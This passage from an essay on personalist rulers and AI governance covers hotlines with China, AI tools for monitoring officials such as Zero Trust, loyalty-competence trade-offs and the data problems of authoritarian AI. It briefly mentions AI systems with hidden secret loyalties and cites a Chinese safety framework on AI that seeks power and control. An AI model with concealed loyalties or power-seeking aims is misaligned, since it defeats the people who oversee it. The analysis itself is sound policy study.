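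A personalist ruler gives up very little by making this promise, because he presumably wants his forces to obey him and not a machine. Xi may have a similar motive for discussing AI risks more generally. Lonergan notes that China regards AI as a matter of regime and party security as well as international security, and Mahmood reports that China's spy chief has called it a serious threat to the party's rule. But outsiders couldn't check whether a human had really approved a particular strike or had merely pressed a button when a computer recommended it.

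### Quick deals and broken channels

Some of this history supports the view that a dominant leader can deliver an agreement quickly. Xi accepted the incident channel in about a week, and no Chinese legislature had to ratify it. But the channel imposes no limits, so his speed is weak evidence of how fast he would accept inspectors. Gaddafi's disarmament is better evidence on that question, but it involved a much smaller programme.

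China has also shown how easily a leader can close such channels. China cancelled several regular military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only after Xi met Biden in November 2023. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second before Biden left office.

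The American record isn't much steadier. Within about a year, the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted the H20, allowed it again and then approved the far better H200. It reversed the order against Anthropic in 18 days. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American promises on AI also depend on one man. Xi has at least taken a consistent public position on human control during two American presidencies, although his commitment is so vague that it is easy to stay consistent.

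An incident channel may go unanswered. On the day in February 2023 that an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Officials under a personalist ruler may be afraid to say anything to a foreign government until he has decided what happened. That might take too long in an AI incident, particularly if the officials who brief him are the ones he would blame.

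## What autocrats learn, and fail to learn, through AI

A personalist ruler might use AI to find out what his subordinates hide, because an AI system can compare power bills, chip inventories and bank records without waiting for an official to report them. That would help most proposals for governing AI, which depend on him knowing what his own laboratories are doing and what his rivals have threatened. Researchers disagree about whether using AI this way would work, and nearly all their evidence comes from policing, censorship and corruption cases, not from advanced AI projects.

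### Why a ruler may prefer a worse adviser

In modelling defence ministers, Radtke assumes that competent ones are more likely to overthrow the ruler. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer a reason in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A competent adviser is better at judging which plots will succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betraying the ruler.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plots against a ruler are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and half are weak, with a 10 per cent chance. An adviser who joins a plot gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, he sees a 45 per cent chance of success, so joining is worth 45 − 55 = −10 to him and he stays loyal. If he can, he joins the strong plots, which are worth 80 − 20 = 60 to him, so the ruler is safer with an adviser who can't tell the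 difference.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls this a "toy model", meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) reaches a similar result with a different argument. A capable official can expect the next ruler to employ him, so a mediocre one has more to lose if the present ruler falls.

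Both arguments apply to whoever runs a superintelligence project. The person best able to tell a ruler what a model can do would also be among the first to know whether someone could use it against the ruler.

### Watching officials and replacing them

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that AI offers autocrats a way out of this trade-off, by letting them either watch their officials more closely or do without them. In his summary of the article, Gunitsky mentions that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half the country's officials. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and was pleased that the police would never search their homes. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* also lists help with disloyal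 subordinates among AI's main advantages for autocrats.

The best-documented attempt to monitor officials is Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's discipline inspectors. Stephen Chen described it in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (South China Morning Post, 2019). It could draw on more than 150 government databases to map officials' relationships and look for suspicious events, such as a jump in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. If the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, it alerted the authorities. To detect any data that officials might have invented, it could compare sources and even check satellite images to see whether a village road existed.

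Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Several local governments then switched it off, and an inspector still using it spoke of "enormous pressure". Gunitsky thinks they probably dropped it because it worked too well for the liking of the bureaucrats it monitored. That is plausible, but Chen's only evidence of the motive was a researcher's guess, and the local governments didn't comment. Some officials objected that no law allowed a machine to search sensitive databases. The system was also poor at explaining its conclusions.

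The numbers don't show that Zero Trust was unusually effective. China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees over roughly the same period, so the people it caught made up about 0.6 per cent of the total. The trial covered about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area, in poor and remote places that its designers chose partly to avoid provoking powerful officials.

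Xi pushed the idea again in January 2025, when he called for more anti-corruption tools, and new guidelines direct authorities to use AI to look for rigged bids, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A similar system in Zhejiang province led investigators to Feng Jiang, an administrator who had taken bribes from bidders, and to several other cases (OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026)). Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) describes Chinese inspectors using DeepSeek's models for this work. Local resistance can apparently delay such systems but not stop a determined leader.

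This method suits bribery because money leaves records in several places. A large training run also leaves records, since it uses electricity and chips that someone had to buy. A ruler could probably use a system like Zero Trust to catch a laboratory running more chips than it admitted. The system would help him much less if the laboratory's staff had seen a model behave dangerously and written nothing down.

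### The engineers who remain

Replacing officials with AI leaves the ruler dependent on the people who build and maintain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. These engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler and in what form. During a mutiny like Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, they could delay alerts by a few hours or let a camera network fail, and the ruler might never learn they had done it on purpose.

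In Egorov and Sonin's terms, such an engineer is an unusually dangerous adviser. He sees the reports on every plot, so he can judge better than anyone which one will succeed. The autocrat can't secure his loyalty by choosing someone less competent, because an incompetent engineer couldn't run the system.

Removing the engineer might not remove the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. They also worry about AI workers loyal only to a head of state, which a personalist ruler would want. He would need technical experts to tell him whether his systems were loyal to him or secretly loyal to someone else, and those experts might be the people he was trying to check.

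Gunitsky's evidence that regimes already understand this comes from Russia. Roughly 13 per cent of its IT workers left after the invasion of Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *Russia Plays Tug of War* (2024)). Putin mostly tried to keep the rest with incentives. A week after the invasion, he signed an order promising money for their housing and salaries (the Kremlin's *Executive Order on measures to boost IT industry in Russia* (2022)). Later that month the government let IT workers aged 27 and under postpone military service if they had a degree and a year's experience (AFP's *Russia 'postpones' military service for IT specialists* (2022)). Putin later raised the age limit to 30 (Bashinform's *Russia has raised age limit for deferment from service for IT specialists* (2023)).

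When Putin mobilised reservists in September 2022, the defence ministry exempted many IT and banking staff, but recruiters didn't always comply. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cited a report that ministry officials had reprimanded recruiters for this (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 24*, 2022). One man who worked on Russia's payment system received his summons the day the ministry announced the exemptions and died in combat 20 days later. His lawyer said he was entitled to a deferment and that more than seven complaints had achieved nothing (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Russia conscripted Raiffeisen Bank’s IT specialist killed in Ukraine*).

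The exemptions show that the Kremlin thought it needed programmers. They are weak evidence that Putin fears what AI engineers might hide from him, because any government at war would try to keep its banks and telephone networks running. The failures seem more relevant. The ministry struggled to control its own recruiters even with an explicit order and a public announcement, and AI monitoring would have to work through the same kind of state.

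### False alarms and frightened data

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that better technology can't solve the problem. Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms and anger, while a high one misses real threats. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous. It would find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

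The odds are better for a small group. If one of 1,000 engineers were deceiving the ruler, the same system would flag him and about ten others. The ruler could investigate them all. But if he dismissed them all to be safe, he would lose about ten loyal experts he couldn't easily replace, and the remaining staff would have a new reason to keep quiet.

The data may be wrong before any system analyses them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials hide unrest when the central government wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anyone reading those codes in Beijing would have seen a health risk rather than a banking scandal. Software vendors add their own exaggerations, and the result looks more authoritative than an official's word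 because it is a number.

Repression also changes what citizens write. Platforms such as WeChat and Weibo use AI to remove forbidden posts (Carnegie Endowment (2026)), and people learn not to write them. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem, meaning that the more a state represses, the less its AI can learn from what people say. Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), censorship AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship before, and the drop was larger in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix the problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that such data record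 what people will say in public, which may be quite different from what they believe.

Yang and Roberts (2023) note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from freer countries can fill some of the gaps. AI also works well for some kinds of control. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* finds that facial recognition and movement tracking do what regimes want, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects.

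Nobody seems to have run a test like Yang's on reports from AI laboratories, but the same thing could happen there. If staff record only 20 of 100 dangerous failures because they fear punishment, a system that summarises their records perfectly will still miss the other 80. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, warn that AI can make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions in this way. A ruler who trusted the summary might be worse off than one who, like Saddam, knew his staff were hiding things.

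A ruler could also question a chatbot directly. A general model could explain how AI systems escape control, which few of his ministers could do as well and which a minister might lose his job for doing. This might be the most useful thing AI could do for his judgement. But a public model would have little information about his secret projects or his rivals' private warnings. For those he would need a special version with access to classified files, and the officials who prepared it would choose the files.

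### What Xi, Putin and the Gulf rulers have heard

Xi has had at least two documented briefings on AI, at Politburo study sessions in October 2018 and April 2025. The computer scientist Gao Wen and the engineer Zheng Nanning gave the lectures. After the second session, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The official summaries give Xi's remarks in detail but not the lectures, so outsiders don't know what the professors told him about superintelligence.

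At both sessions Xi asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He could have meant preventing AI from escaping human control, or preventing foreigners and dissidents from using it against the party. Some Chinese officials clearly have the first danger in mind. A national standards committee's 2024 safety framework mentions AI that might seek power and try to take control from humans. The Economist asked the same year whether Xi himself was an AI "doomer". He had written a warm letter to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who takes such risks seriously, but the letter praised Yao's career and doesn't show that Xi shares his fears.

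When Putin made his best-known remark about AI, that the leader in it will rule the world, he also warned of threats that are hard to predict. In a February 2024 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said that nobody could stop AI research, but that countries would negotiate rules once they recognised the danger of uncontrolled development, as they had with nuclear weapons. This is close to the reasoning behind an AI treaty, but it delays agreement until somebody convinces him that the danger has arrived. Herman Gref, one of the people who regularly present AI to him in public, has little reason to advise a halt, because he runs Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops one of Russia's main AI models.

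Saudi Arabia and the UAE, like China, signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Ministers and envoys attended the summit, so the signatures don't show that any ruler has thought about the warning. Sheikh Tahnoun is probably the person best placed to warn the UAE's president about AI, but he has a financial interest in building it through G42.

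Xi and Putin have probably encountered the general idea that AI could be dangerous. None of the statements above mentions a foreign threat to sabotage an AI project. Claims that either man secretly expects superintelligence, or dismisses it, are speculation.

### Red lines, declarations and hotlines

Suppose rivals have announced that they will sabotage any project that fully automates AI research. A laboratory's managers might understate how much of the work their AI already does, and the ruler would cross the red line without knowing it. Or they might exaggerate their progress to win money and favour, as Kamil did when he told Saddam that a bomb was close. That could be just as dangerous, because foreign spies who intercepted the report would see that the ruler was being told his project was close to full automation. The rivals might then attack it when it was still years away.

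The rivals' warning also has to reach the autocrat. If his intelligence services use AI to sort foreign messages by importance, they face the same choice of threshold as the police. If they set it low, he gets supposed threats every day and stops reading them, but if they set it high, the system may filter out an important warning.

Declarations of large training runs would be less affected, since AI is relatively good at checking physical quantities. A ruler could use it to compare laboratories' reports with their electricity use and chip purchases before he signed anything. Without such checks, he might unknowingly sign a false declaration, which his rivals would probably treat as a lie. Even if he discovered an illegal run, he would need somebody to shut it down. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that a regime's enforcers can shirk or disobey however much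 the ruler sees.

An incident hotline such as the new US-China channel depends most on honest reporting of bad news. Suppose that news of an accident has to pass through four officials, each of whom passes it on 80 per cent of the time. It reaches the ruler about 41 per cent of the time. If an AI system that reads the laboratory's logs replaced the four officials with one team of engineers, as honest as each official, the news would reach the ruler 80 per cent of the time. But if the engineers caused the accident, they might report it only 20 per cent of the time, and the ruler would have been better off with the officials.

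The Chernobyl accident of 1986 shows how measurements can make this worse. The radiation meters the plant's staff first used couldn't read above 3.6 roentgens per hour. Managers reported roughly that figure to their superiors and told Moscow that the reactor was intact, although the true level near the reactor was thousands of times higher. The Soviet Union had no personalist ruler at the time, so such a mistake can happen without fear of one man. The government announced the accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Foreigners might also be the first to notice an AI accident, if a model began attacking computers abroad. Their warning could then be the first accurate report the ruler received, and he would have to believe it over his own officials.
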